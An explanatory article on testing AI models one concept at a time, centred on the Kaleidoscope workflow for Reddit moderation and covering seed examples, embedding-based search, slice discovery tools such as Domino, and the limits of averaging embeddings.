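# Testing AI models with concept sets: from a few examples to a specification of behaviour

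## Why test a model one concept at a time

A concept set is a collection of varied examples of one idea a person cares about, such as xenophobic attacks or piracy. People who want to know whether an AI model suits their purposes build such a set, write down how the model should behave on it, and count how often it behaves that way. *Kaleidoscope* (Suresh, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2023) turns this into a workflow, with software for people who know a setting well but may never have written a program. The workflow takes a fair amount of human effort. The usual way of judging a model takes much less because it produces one score for everything at once.

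### What a single score leaves out

Developers usually split their data into three parts. They train the model on one part, use another to choose between versions, and hold back the last part, the test set, until the end. Because the test set is new to the model, the model's accuracy on it (the share of examples it gets right) estimates how well the model will do on new data of the same kind.

Suppose a test set holds 1,000 comments from an online forum, 50 of them xenophobic. A model can reach 95% accuracy by getting all 50 wrong and the other 950 right, or by getting all 50 right and 50 of the others wrong. If a category makes up a share p of the data and overall accuracy is A, accuracy on the category can be as low as (A − (1 − p)) / p, or zero if that is negative. Here A is 0.95 and p is 0.05, so the bound is zero, and accuracy on these 50 comments could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. Even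 a model with 99% overall accuracy could get a fifth of the xenophobic comments wrong.

An overall score can hide where a model fails, because models don't spread their mistakes evenly. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) describes a model that looked for collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. It scored 0.87 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 means that the model ranks every X-ray with the condition above every one without it. A radiologist who reviewed the errors noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. The model scored 0.94 on cases with a drain and 0.77 on cases without. Since 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had a drain, the overall score mostly reflected patients whom doctors had already treated.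 The untreated patients were in far more danger.

Language models show the same unevenness. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues, 2025) cites results on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, where the overall score was 54% but scores on individual topics ranged from 27% to 74%. This unevenness can change which model people choose. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (Paquin and Jain, 2026) analysed the results of 1,000 models on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam across many subjects. It found that someone who needs a model for technical reasoning and picks from the top fifty by overall score would miss roughly 22% of the top fifty on technical questions.

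Averages do not always mislead, though. In *The Flaw of Averages*, Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025) measured how evenly 36 models performed across the parts of 19 benchmarks, then removed some of the questions of the kinds each benchmark had too many of. Accuracy stayed fairly stable on BoolQ, which has yes-or-no questions, but shifted substantially on the medical benchmark PubMedQA. A reader who has only the average score cannot tell whether it would stay stable or shift.

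One remedy is to score the model separately on each slice, a subset of the data chosen for its own evaluation. This requires someone to know that the category exists and label its members first. In the X-ray study, a radiologist had to label the drains by hand. Forum comments likewise don't come labelled for xenophobia or diet advice.

### Moderation on Reddit

Reddit is a discussion site divided into communities called subreddits. Volunteer moderators write each community's rules and remove comments that break them, and software can help by estimating the probability that a comment should be removed. *The Bureaucratization of the Internet* (Van Koevering, Liu and Kleinberg, 2026) describes millions of these communities, each enforcing its own norms. In *Reddit Rules and Rulers*, Leibmann, Weld and colleagues (2025) collected 67,545 distinct rules from 5,225 communities. About 72% of the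 communities had a rule on respect for others, 23% had one on illegal content, including piracy, and 20% had one on divisive subjects such as politics. Suresh and colleagues note that some communities ban talk of guns or diet advice, while others allow it.

These differences cause a problem that slicing the test data can't fix. Measuring accuracy requires a right answer for each comment, but the right answer can depend on the community. A comment that recommends a week of fasting breaks the rules in a community that bans diet advice but is acceptable in one that allows it. A model that receives only the text will treat the comment the same way in both communities, so it will be wrong in one of them.

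The Kaleidoscope user study involved 13 Reddit users and moderators. One participant, working with comments from the subreddit r/movies, built a set of comments about piracy and found that the model flagged 8% of them. On his set of personal attacks, the model did what he wanted 98% of the time. He doubted that the model would suit r/movies, where piracy mattered, but thought it might help in another community he moderated, where most of the removed comments were plain insults.

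Communities with similar written rules can still remove different comments. In *Decoding the Rule Book*, Kim, Beniwal and colleagues (2025) trained a separate classifier on each community's past removals and compared how the classifiers scored the same words. The word "Russian" scored 0.96 for removal in r/politics, where users accused one another of being Russian spies, compared with an average of 0.56. But *Hybrid Approaches to Detect Comments Violating Macro Norms on Reddit* (2019) lists eight norms that hold across most of 100 communities, including norms against racist and homophobic slurs and abuse of moderators. Still, many hostile comments, such as "Immigrants don't belong here", contain no slur.

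### From one comment to a test

A moderator who has seen that comment may want to know whether a model would catch others like it. The *target model* is the model being tested, as distinct from any other model that helps build or score the test. The *concept* is the category the moderator has in mind, in this case xenophobic attacks. A concept is meaningful and matters to the people testing the model, but it may have no exact definition. The *concept set* is the collection of actual comments that represents the concept.

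In Kaleidoscope, the moderator starts by finding a few examples of xenophobia, called seed examples. They may remember one from experience, such as "immigrants don't belong here", or search the community's comments for "immigrant" and pick out the ones that fit. They don't have to define xenophobia at this stage. This is a large part of the appeal, since most people can recognise an attack of this kind long before they can write a definition that works on real comments.

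Next the moderator generalises from the seeds, because one comment makes a poor test. If the target model flags "immigrants don't belong here", the moderator knows only how the model treats that comment. The model may flag anything that contains "immigrants". So the software searches the community's data for comments with a similar meaning. It uses *embeddings*, which are lists of numbers that represent texts or images, computed so that similar items tend to lie close together. "Send them all back where they came from" has no word in common with the seed comment, but a good embedding should place the two near each other. The moderator adds the comments that fit to the seeds and searches again from the larger set.

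The moderator's idea of the concept tends to change as they read comments. Suresh and colleagues describe how a set of xenophobic attacks might split into anti-Semitic and anti-Asian attacks once the moderator sees the comments. The same search might also turn up a comment that mocks somebody for taking offence, which could become the first example in a different set.

Then comes specifying and testing. The moderator states what the target model should do, in this case flag every comment in the set for removal, and the software runs the model on all of them. The *failure rate* is the share of examples in a set on which the target model does not behave as specified:

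failure rate = examples on which the model departs from the specification ÷ all examples in the set

If the set holds 120 comments and the model flags 90, it fails on 30, a failure rate of 25%. For the piracy set from r/movies, the failure rate was 92%. A specification can also compare outputs, for instance by requiring that the model be more likely to flag xenophobic attacks than civil discussion.

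Testing one concept at a time keeps rare concepts visible, since those 120 comments get their own figure even if they make up a thousandth of what the community posts. Suresh and colleagues also see a use in writing the expectation down. They draw on the idea that trust in a system should rest on something like a contract specifying what the system will do in a particular setting. The moderator's tests can form part of that contract.

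### Templates and filters

Kaleidoscope was a response to two earlier tools that also replaced a single overall score with more detailed results. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) presented one of them, CheckList, which borrows from software testing. Its users check one ability at a time, such as handling negation, names or typing errors. To produce test cases in bulk, a user writes a template, such as "I {NEGATION} {POS_VERB} the {THING}", and supplies a list of words for each gap. CheckList then generates every combination, so three lists of ten words give a thousand sentences such as "I didn't love the food". Google's commercial tool for telling positive from negative opinions failed 76.4% of one such set of negated sentences. In a user study, practitioners who had CheckList found almost three times as many bugs as those who didn't.

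Errudite (Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2019) is a tool for filtering existing data. Users write queries in a small formal language that refers to linguistic features, such as a text's length, its parts of speech, and the people or dates it mentions. Instead of "long questions", they ask for questions of more than 20 tokens, a token being roughly a word or punctuation mark. A query like this selects the same group whoever runs it, whereas people can interpret an ordinary description differently. When Wu and colleagues gave experts the same published description of a type of error and asked each to find the errors it covered, the resulting groups ranged from 13.8% to 45.2% of all the model's errors.

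The concept "comments giving diet advice" is hard to capture with either tool. A template such as "You should {VERB} {FOOD}" will produce hundreds of sentences like "You should avoid bread". It will never produce "stopped eating after six and lost twenty pounds, just saying", which gives advice as an anecdote, unless the user thinks of that form and writes a template for it. A filter for words about food and eating might catch the anecdote, but it would also catch recipes, complaints about restaurants and "you should try the bread here". Diet advice differs from other talk about food in what the writer is trying to get the reader to do, not in length or grammar, and neither tool has a feature for that.

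"Immigrants don't belong here" raises the same problem. A filter on "immigrants" keeps "my parents are immigrants" and misses "send them all back". Suresh and colleagues had this problem when they used Errudite to look for political comments in r/funny, a humour community that bans them. Their filter on politicians' names returned "Donald Trump had a cameo? I must have missed it." They compared all three tools on this task and concluded that the older two are better for testing general linguistic abilities and Kaleidoscope is better for testing topics.

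Concept sets are less precise than templates or queries, which specify exactly what belongs, because a concept set is defined only by its members. The disagreement that Wu and colleagues found among experts could easily recur here. For example, two moderators who both set out to collect diet advice could end up with rather different sets of comments.

### The models have changed since 2023

The Kaleidoscope study tested two models that are now outdated, Detoxify and a TweetNLP classifier for offensive language. Detoxify was trained on Wikipedia comments that crowdworkers had rated for toxicity, and the TweetNLP classifier was trained on tweets. Both score a text without any information about the community it appears in. Newer moderation models can use that information. The ones in OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) take a written policy as input, which the developer supplies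 at the moment of use, so a moderator could include a rule against diet advice.

That means the model is no longer certain to be wrong somewhere, but it may still not apply the rule as the moderators would. The evidence so far is not encouraging. Kim and colleagues found that ChatGPT predicted removals across 97 communities no better when given the official rules than when given only the community's name. They suggest that the criteria moderators use often cannot be inferred from the stated rules.

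*The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models, including GPT-5 Mini, on moderation cases, giving them each comment with its community's name, description and rules. On a scale where guessing gives about 0.5 and perfect agreement is 1, the best model scored about 0.61 on cases that human moderators had settled without dispute and about 0.51 on cases where they had contradicted one another. The communities were mostly political and controversial, and much stronger models now exist, so the exact figures will have dated. But about one in seven of the study's moderation cases involved a dispute, and a model that interpreted rules better would still have to guess which way a given community's moderators lean.

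The workflow carries over to such models without much change, because it needs only a target model whose output someone can compare with a specification. For a chatbot, the examples become prompts, and "should flag" becomes "should refuse" or "should answer from the policy document". Scoring gets harder, since somebody has to judge free text. In *Project Kaleidoscope*, Tan, Jaggi and colleagues (2026) describe an unrelated tool with the same name, built for teams testing applications such as a human-resources chatbot and a procurement assistant. They make a similar complaint, that public benchmarks rarely match a team's own users and policies. Their tool uses language models to score the answers and withholds the automated score when none of those models agrees well enough with human reviewers.

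## Finding the first examples of a concept

Testers build the rest of a concept set from its seed examples. If every seed for xenophobic attacks contains the word "immigrants", a search for similar comments will mostly return other comments about immigrants and may never find insults about somebody's accent. Testers find seeds in several places, and each place yields more of some kinds of example than others.

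### Memory and written rules

In the Kaleidoscope study, Suresh and colleagues asked participants to think of comments that would worry them or break their subreddit's rules. Some drew on offensive comments they had seen or their own posts that moderators had removed. Others worked from the rules. Their sets included "colorism", "covert racism" and "self-promotion". A moderator of r/TIFU, where people share their own mistakes, built a set of "fake callouts", comments that accuse a poster of making the story up. Moderators there usually remove these comments, but an outsider probably wouldn't think to test for them.

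When people draw examples from memory, they recall what struck them. A moderator who has spent the week deleting slurs will think of slurs, and no moderator can remember a violation that nobody caught. Written rules don't depend on recent events, but a rule like "be civil" doesn't include examples, so the tester still has to find some. Because rules mostly describe what people may not write, they are also little help in finding acceptable comments that a model might wrongly flag, though the participants' sets did include one of that kind, "civil discussion about race".

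### Searching for "mods"

Suresh and colleagues give the example of a tester who wants to know whether a model would catch abuse of the moderators in r/news, a subreddit for news stories. The tester types "mods" into the search bar, guessing that most such comments contain the word. The software finds every comment containing it and sorts them into three clusters using K-means, a standard algorithm. K-means places a chosen number of centre points among the comments' embeddings, assigns each comment to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its comments, and repeats the last two steps until the clusters stop changing. The tester then sees each cluster's comments and its most typical words.

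One cluster contains long rants and discussions about moderators, another contains anti-Islamic insults aimed at moderators, and the last contains short, hostile remarks. In the example, the tester decides that the anti-Islamic insults and the short remarks should be treated the same way, so they take seeds from both for a set called "insulting mods".

Leaving out the rants narrows the concept from "abuse of moderators" to "short, aggressive abuse of moderators". This may be what r/news wants, if it allows long criticism of its moderators. But the test no longer covers insults in the middle of long complaints, which a model might well find harder to catch. The model flagged 34.2% of the finished set, but because the other two clusters were merged, we can't tell from that figure alone whether it did better on the anti-Islamic insults or on the rest. Keeping the two clusters apart would have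 given a figure for each.

The tester has to choose the number of clusters before running k-means, so getting three clusters does not mean the comments fell into exactly three kinds. When Suresh and colleagues searched r/funny for "Trump", they again got three clusters: discussions of race, discussions of the election, and short insults. With five clusters, the tester might have noticed a distinction among the rants and kept some of them.

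The initial word search, like the filter on "immigrants", misses relevant comments, such as a complaint about "the censorship here". It also misses words that people disguise, as in "p1rate bay". Participants partly got around this by picking up new search words as they read. One started with "liberal", found a comment containing "SJW" (short for "social justice warrior", a term of mockery for progressives), searched for that, and went on to "snowflake". She recognised these words at once but hadn't thought of them at the start.

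Someone with no search word in mind can browse instead. Kaleidoscope draws every comment as a dot on a two-dimensional map, with similar comments close together, and shows the text when the user points at a dot. This is a good way to come across a concept by chance, but reducing the embeddings from hundreds of dimensions to two will place some unrelated comments side by side and separate some related ones. Rare concepts are also easier to miss than common topics, because they may appear as a few scattered dots rather than a large clump.

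Searching and browsing both depend on what is in the data. Suresh and colleagues used 15,000 comments from each subreddit, 5,000 of which moderators had removed. This high share of removed comments makes violations easier to find, but the sample can't be used to estimate how common they are. Some concepts were rare in the data. A participant looking for positive discussions of LGBT topics in r/funny kept finding negative ones, and others found too little about China or celebrity news to build a set.

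### What product teams do

Teams that build products on language models often start with no data of this kind, because nobody has used the product yet. Lee and Kahng (2026), in *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution*, interviewed five practitioners working on products such as banking chatbots and a tool that turns plain questions into database queries. They came up with some test inputs by thinking about the task, such as questions graded from easy to hard, and others by thinking about users, who will "try anything" with a bank's chatbot, including requests unrelated to banking. Business clients also prohibited some behaviours, such as mentioning a competitor's products.

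These test cases were often just a list in a shared document. In one team, three developers spent sessions of one to two hours typing in queries and reading the logs. If the results looked good after roughly 100 queries in total, they settled on the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before any user's message. Another practitioner could get people to review outputs properly only about once a month. Unforeseen cases came from colleagues and early users, and the teams typically responded by adding a rule to the prompt.

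Five interviews can't establish how common this is, but a larger study had similar findings. In *Results-Actionability Gap*, van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 practitioners. Twelve began with informal "vibe checks", and 17 collected feedback from users. The practitioners had difficulty imagining what users would ask, and some tested only the "happy path", where users behave as the designers expect. Seed examples that developers invent will tend to miss unexpected behaviour in the same way.

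### Complaints and logs

Once a product is in use, its failures are an obvious source of seeds. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures, along with the checks that developers already run by hand. It suggests looking through the bug tracker and support queue and prioritising the problems that affect users most. It also warns against collecting only cases where a behaviour should occur. If a team only tests whether its agent searches the web when it should, the agent may end up searching too much.

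Complaints are a skewed sample of failures because a user has to notice a problem before reporting it. *MonitrLLM* (2026) describes a collection of student-reported conversations in which the researchers counted a failure only when the student's own note or rating signalled an unmet goal. This rule follows the student's view of what went wrong, but it leaves out conversations in which the student happily accepted a wrong answer.

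Many complaints concern problems outside the model. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026) examined 705 failures reported by users of open-source language models and traced the main reliability problems to the surrounding software, its configuration and its deployment. A practitioner in legal research told van der Maden and colleagues that signals such as a bare thumbs-down can't show which of several possible failures occurred. Another practitioner had seen developers call something a bug while the user was delighted with it, so people who have seen the same example may still disagree about whether it is a failure.

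Reading the logs catches some of the problems users don't report. hamel.dev's *AI Evals*, a guide by two people who have taught the subject to more than 5,000 engineers and product managers, calls this error analysis. Someone who knows the field reads traces, which are complete records of what the user and the system did, and writes free-text notes on whatever looks wrong. They review at least 30 traces before an AI suggests any failures, since its guesses could bias them. They then group similar notes into categories, and the AI searches for further cases, which the person accepts or rejects. The guide suggests reading about 100 varied traces and continuing until new ones reveal nothing new. Each category can then become a concept, with its traces as seeds.

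The guide advises against writing detailed criteria first, because reviewers working through a checklist overlook problems that aren't on it. For example, a support agent might pass every refund request to a human, as the policy requires, and only someone reading the conversations would see how much this frustrates customers. The advice is based on the writers' experience rather than a controlled comparison, but it fits the example of "SJW" and "snowflake", which the participant recognised only when she saw them.

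What a reader notices still depends on what they have already read. For *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (2025), researchers read 900 records of AI agents working on simulated tasks, without choosing categories in advance. They read one model's records at a time, so when they spotted a new pattern in a later model, they went back to check the earlier models for it. A product team that reads its logs in date order would also need to recheck earlier logs when it spots a new pattern.

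The main weakness of this approach is that it can miss rare problems. If a problem occurs in a share p of conversations, the chance that n randomly chosen conversations contain no case of it is (1 − p)ⁿ. If it occurs in one conversation out of 100, someone who reads 100 random conversations has a 37% chance of never seeing it. Choosing varied traces may improve the odds of finding a case, and the guide recommends adding queries designed to stress the system's rules. A written rule also helps because it can describe a problem that hasn't yet appeared in the logs.

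### Automatic slice discovery

Slice discovery methods search a dataset for groups of similar examples on which the target model does badly, so nobody has to think of the groups first. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) introduces a three-step method of this kind. The Stanford AI Lab blog post *Discovering systematic errors with cross-modal embeddings* demonstrates it by testing how well a common image classifier recognises cars.

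Domino first embeds each photo with CLIP, a model that places pictures and phrases in the same space, so the words "race car" lie near photos of race cars.

Next it sorts the photos into groups, using what they look like and what the classifier got wrong about them at the same time. It looks for the groups that maximise

Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(j) · P(zᵢ | j) · P(yᵢ | j)^γ · P(ŷᵢ | j)^γ

Here i runs over the photos and j over the groups. P(j) is the share of photos in group j, zᵢ is a photo's embedding, yᵢ is its correct label and ŷᵢ is the classifier's prediction. The last three factors measure how typical the photo's embedding, label and prediction are of the group. The user sets γ, the weight on labels and predictions. At γ = 0, Domino sorts by appearance alone, much as Kaleidoscope clusters comments by meaning. If γ is very large, Domino puts all the missed cars together, whatever they look like.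 A value in between gives groups of photos that look alike and share a type of mistake.

Finally, Domino describes each group in words. It averages the embeddings in the group, subtracts the average for the group's most common class, and searches a list of thousands of phrases for the one that best matches the result. Without the subtraction, the best match for a group of missed cars might be "car".

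The classifier struggled with race cars and with photos taken inside cars. As the blog post points out, a company that makes self-driving cars may not care about interiors, but a broadcaster with the rights to Formula 1 would care a lot about race cars. So somebody still has to decide which groups matter.

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 cases, each with a model that they had made perform badly on a known slice. Domino found 36% of the slices, while earlier methods found at most 23%. The researchers warn that tools like Domino could give people a false sense of security. Domino also needs the correct label for every example. A subreddit could use its moderators' past removals as labels, but Domino would then find only where the model differs from those decisions, including the bad decisions.

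A harder test is whether a model still fails on a discovered group when given new data. Gao, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models*, took Domino's descriptions of groups that a strong image classifier had got wrong, collected new photos that matched them, and ran the classifier again. It failed on 7% to 9% of the new photos, depending on how Domino had worded the descriptions. For topics that people had found by steering a search towards failures, the rate was 28%. These averages exclude descriptions that made no sense, such as "a photo of skiing at sandal", or missed the relevant object. Such descriptions made up a third of the total with one way of wording them and over 60% with the other.

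Chance probably explains part of the drop. If 1,000 groups of ten photos each had a true failure rate of 10%, about 13 would contain four or more failures by luck, and a method that looks for bad groups would pick out those 13. On fresh photos, their failure rate would return to about 10%.

Newer methods group errors differently. *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings* groups errors that trace back to similar training examples, on the view that errors in a group should share a cause. Its method beat earlier ones on two benchmarks, but it needs the training data, which a company's customers rarely have. *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (2026) uses a language model to label individual errors and sort them into categories, across 35 datasets. The categories have readable names, but a tester should still check them on fresh examples. People may also misunderstand what the errors in a group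 have in common.

### Starting from failures or from rules

Complaints, error analysis and slice discovery all supply seeds because something went wrong. A written rule supplies a concept whether or not the model has trouble with it. For someone who wants to repair a model, failures are the natural place to start. They cause problems for someone who wants to know how often the model fails. If a set of n examples includes s seeds that are all failures, and the model fails on a share f of the rest, the measured failure rate is

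(s + f(n − s)) / n

If a set of 120 examples includes 20 seeds chosen because the model failed on them, and the true failure rate is 10%, the measured rate will be 25%. Removing the seeds afterwards helps, but perhaps not enough, because the tester chose the other examples for their similarity to the seeds and the model may fail on them for the same reason. Such a set can also make a comparison between models unfair, since it was built around the weaknesses of only one of them.

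A concept taken from a rule avoids this, but it may be too broad to reveal much. Gao and colleagues found that the same strong classifier failed on only 1.3% of photos retrieved with plain descriptions such as "a photo of a banana". The 28% came from narrower topics about the same everyday objects, including bananas on kitchen countertops. A tester who had stopped at "banana" would have concluded that the classifier had no real problem. Gao and colleagues measured the failure rate on the narrower topics using photos that the people searching for failures had not seen. A moderator can do much the same by choosing a concept based on a failure, then collecting new comments to measure how often the model fails on it.

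## Growing the set with similar examples from real data

Once a moderator has a few seed examples, the rest of the set can come from comments the community has already written. Suresh and colleagues preferred this to asking users to write the examples. People can often recall one comment that worries them, but inventing a hundred varied ones is much harder. Real comments also contain the spelling and in-jokes of the community where the model will be used.

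### The search loop

Kaleidoscope embeds every comment in the subreddit's data with the Universal Sentence Encoder, a publicly available language model. The rest is a loop:

1. The user selects some examples, which at first are the seeds.
2. The software averages their embeddings to get a single point.
3. It measures the straight-line (Euclidean) distance from that point to each comment and retrieves the nearest ones.
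4. It sorts these into clusters with k-means and lists each cluster's most typical words.
5. The user accepts whole clusters or single comments.
6. The accepted comments join the selected examples, and the software returns to step 2.

In symbols, if the selected examples have embeddings a₁ to aₙ, the software computes their average

ā = (a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ) / n

and ranks each comment x by ‖x − ā‖, its distance from that average.

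The "insulting mods" set began with hostile r/news comments that contained the word "mods". In Suresh and colleagues' walk-through, the search then returned comments that attacked the moderators without using that word. One complained that "holy hell is the censorship here is bad", and another asked why anyone would delete a heavily upvoted post. The user can then search all the comments for "censorship", or select the area of the map around the set and look for anything the ranking missed. After four or five rounds, the new results mostly repeated what the user already had. The set then held 187 examples, enough to estimate a rough failure rate but not to make fine comparisons between models.

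### Repetition and drift

Users can stop when new comments are too similar to the accepted ones to add variety, or when they no longer fit the concept. Which happens first depends largely on the data. If a subreddit has hundreds of insults aimed at moderators, the results will probably become repetitive first. If it has only ten, the search will soon return comments about something else.

Neither sign proves that the set is complete. When results repeat, the user has exhausted the comments near the current average, but the data may still contain a different kind of insult. Participants in the Kaleidoscope study often responded by searching for a related word and starting again from the results. For "LGBT attacks", for example, the first search word was "gay" and a later one was "trans". Repetition after several fresh starts is better evidence of coverage than repetition after one, though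 Suresh and colleagues call repetition a heuristic rather than a guarantee.

Drift is harder to interpret because the data may have run out of examples, or the average may have moved to an unhelpful place while plenty remain. A user can check which by searching again from only two or three of the accepted comments.

The data was clearly the problem for the participant who wanted "positive LGBT discussions" from r/funny, where negative comments were much more common. The embeddings may have made this worse, since friendly and hostile comments about the same subject can have similar embeddings. Suresh and colleagues suggest that the software could switch to another source, such as r/LGBT, when the nearest comments are further away than some threshold. That would fill the set, but with comments from people who write differently, so the set would be a weaker test of how the model would behave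 in r/funny.

### The user study

Ten of the study's 13 participants were ordinary Reddit users and three were moderators. Suresh and colleagues found them through r/SampleSize (a subreddit for recruiting study participants), their own institutions' networks and messages to moderators. All spent at least five hours a week on Reddit, and each received $20.

Each session lasted between 48 and 62 minutes. The researchers spent the first 15 minutes on an introduction, in which they built and tested a set of insults against moderators. They then asked participants to imagine that their subreddit was considering an automated moderation model and to find out whether the model would suit it. Each participant worked with comments from a subreddit they knew and chose their own concepts. The researchers answered questions about how the software worked but gave no advice on what to test.

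Participants took between 3 and 12 minutes to build a set, and the sets had 122 examples on average. Building a set of that size in three minutes leaves about a second and a half per comment, too little to read most of them. Participants usually skimmed a cluster and its typical words, then added the whole cluster. If four comments in a cluster of 40 don't belong, someone who reads five at random has a 57% chance of missing all four.

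The searches also gave participants new ideas. Besides the participant who went from "liberal" to "SJW" and "snowflake", others came across acronyms they hadn't thought of, such as "BLM" (Black Lives Matter), and used them as search words. Some split or redefined their concepts along the way. The researchers expected participants to find new search words and looked for this when they reviewed the recordings. They don't report how many did, but the examples are specific enough to show that it happens.

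The study had no comparison group, so it can't show that people build better sets this way than with a search bar alone. The best evidence on that is the researchers' own attempt to collect political comments from r/funny. Filtering by politicians' names in Errudite, they found 124 comments, some irrelevant. Starting from "Trump" in Kaleidoscope, they found 272, including comments that mentioned "Bernie" or a "gun-owning republican", terms they hadn't thought to look for.

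### Where averaging fails

A two-dimensional example shows what can go wrong, though real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions. Suppose a moderator has accepted a complaint about censorship at (0,0) and an anti-Islamic insult at (10,0). Their average is (5,0). Three comments remain: a similar complaint at (0,1), a similar insult at (10,1), and a harmless question about the posting rules at (5,1).

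| Comment | Distance to the average | Distance to the nearest accepted example |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless question (5,1) | 1.0 | 5.1 |
| Complaint about censorship (0,1) | 5.1 | 1.0 |
| Anti-Islamic insult (10,1) | 5.1 | 1.0 |

Kaleidoscope's method would rank the harmless question first. Ranking by distance to the nearest accepted example would put it last. A little algebra shows why:

(1/n) Σᵢ ‖x − aᵢ‖² = ‖x − ā‖² + (1/n) Σᵢ ‖aᵢ − ā‖²

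The left side is the comment's average squared distance from all the accepted examples. The last term is the same for every comment, so it doesn't affect the order. Ranking by distance to the average therefore gives the same order as ranking by average squared distance to the examples. A comment can rank high because it is moderately close to all the examples, even if it isn't much like any of them.

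Lopsided sets cause a different problem. If a set has nine complaints at (0,0) and one anti-Islamic insult at (10,0), its average moves to (1,0). The other complaint is now 1.4 from the average, the harmless question 4.1 and the other insult 9.1. The moderator sees more complaints about censorship and accepts them, which pulls the average further towards complaints. Soon the results repeat, and the moderator may stop before seeing the other anti-Islamic insults.

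Using the nearest accepted example has a drawback too, because a comment accepted by mistake will bring in its own neighbours. The same mistake would barely change the average of a hundred examples. A compromise is to cluster the accepted examples and search from the average of each cluster. Kaleidoscope's users can do this by hand by choosing which examples to search from.

Researchers working on search engines knew of this weakness long before. Stanford NLP's *The Rocchio (1971) algorithm* describes a way to improve a search after the user has marked some results as relevant or irrelevant:

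new query = α · (original query) + β · (average of relevant items) − γ · (average of irrelevant items)

The weights α, β and γ set how much each part counts, and reasonable values are 1, 0.75 and 0.15. Kaleidoscope's search is the special case with β = 1 and the other two weights at zero. Many search systems also set γ to zero because positive feedback is much more valuable than negative. According to Stanford NLP's *When does relevance feedback work?*, the method works less well when the relevant items form several clusters.

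Subtracting the rejected comments doesn't solve this. If the moderator rejects the harmless question and γ is 0.15, the search point moves from (5,0) to (4.25, −0.15). Another question just like the rejected one would be 1.4 away, while the nearest true member would be 4.4 away.

Real text shows a similar effect. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single Embeddings*, tested four embedding models on questions that have several correct answers in different documents. All four did worse when the documents' embeddings were further apart. The researchers then trained a model that searches from several points instead of one. This improved results by 4% on one dataset and 21% on the other. On questions whose documents were further apart, the gains were 5% and 144%. These searches began with a question rather than an average of examples, so the gains for concept sets could be quite different,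 but the difficulty is the same. *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026) explains that a single point trained to match scattered documents settles at their centre, where it may not be close enough to any of them.

Choosing the search point more carefully has limits. If three comments lie along a line, no search point on that line has the two outer ones as its nearest two, because the middle one is always closer than one of them. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) show in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* that the number of embedding dimensions limits which groups of documents any query can return as its top results. They built a dataset of simple searches to test this, and state-of-the-art embedding models failed on it.

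### Learning from rejected examples

Kaleidoscope's search doesn't use the comments a user rejects, but a classifier can learn from both accepted and rejected examples. Interactive image search often works this way. *Active Learning via Classifier Impact and Greedy Selection for Interactive Image Retrieval* (2024) describes systems that start from one to five images and train a new classifier after each round of feedback.

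Stretcu, Vendrow and colleagues (2023) built a version for concepts that people interpret differently, such as "gourmet tuna", and describe it in *Agile Modeling*. The user types phrases that describe the concept and, optionally, phrases for similar things that don't count, such as "canned tuna". The software finds the 100 images nearest to each phrase, then shows the user 100 chosen at random from all the results to accept or reject. It trains a small neural network on those decisions, using the images' embeddings as input. The network then scores a large pool of unlabelled images, and the user rates the 100 with the least certain scores. After five rounds of scoring and rating, the user has rated 600 images, including the first 100.

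A network like this can learn that a concept occupies two separate regions. In the example above, it could accept comments near (0,0) and (10,0) and reject those in between, as long as the moderator had rejected a few of them.

Fourteen volunteers each built a classifier, which took about 24 minutes on average. Stretcu and colleagues measured how well these classifiers ranked true examples above other images, and compared them with a ranking by similarity to the concept's name alone. The classifiers scored at least 3% better after five minutes of the user's time and 16% better after 24. For the harder half of the concepts, 600 ratings from the user produced better classifiers than 3,000 from crowdworkers who had the user's written instructions. The embeddings also mattered a good deal, as replacing CLIP with another model, ALIGN, raised the average final score from 0.68 to 0.76, where 1 is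 perfect.

The images the network is least sure about are good for training it, but many are borderline cases, so a concept set made up of them would probably contain far more borderline cases than real use does. To evaluate their classifiers, Stretcu and colleagues instead divided images into ten bands by score and took 20 from each. A tester could do something similar, then accept or reject each image by hand.

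Suresh and colleagues also suggest, as future work, searching for comments that are similar to the set but different enough from every comment already in it. They compare this to a kind of software testing that favours inputs that make a program run code earlier inputs didn't reach. A simple version could take the 200 nearest comments and first show those least like any accepted example. The user would see fewer repeats but would probably have to reject more comments, since the least similar ones are also the most likely to be off topic.

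### Newer embeddings and language-model filters

The Universal Sentence Encoder dates from 2018, and embedding models have improved so much since then that the best ones score almost the same on many standard search benchmarks. *OBLIQ-Bench* (Tchuindjo, Shah and Khattab, 2026) contains harder searches, in which the right documents share a pattern that their wording doesn't reveal. One task uses 72,122 tweets about a single conflict, and a user might search for those that implicitly mock people for treating distant fighting as entertainment. Another uses about 508,000 chatbot conversations, and a user might search for those in which the chatbot broke a formatting instruction several turns after receiving it.

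Every search system did badly on every task, often scoring close to zero. But when the researchers mixed the right documents into a large pool of similar ones, the language model GPT-5.2 was far better at picking them out than Gemini-Embedding-2, the strongest embedding model they tested. The gap also appeared when the query was a maths problem and the system had to find other problems that use the same technique, a task very close to growing a concept set from a seed example.

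The tasks are deliberately hard, because the language model that wrote the queries was told to avoid the documents' own vocabulary. Language models also made many of the relevance judgements. Piracy has its own vocabulary, so an embedding search should do much better on it. "Covert racism", a concept chosen by one Reddit participant, is more like the tweets.

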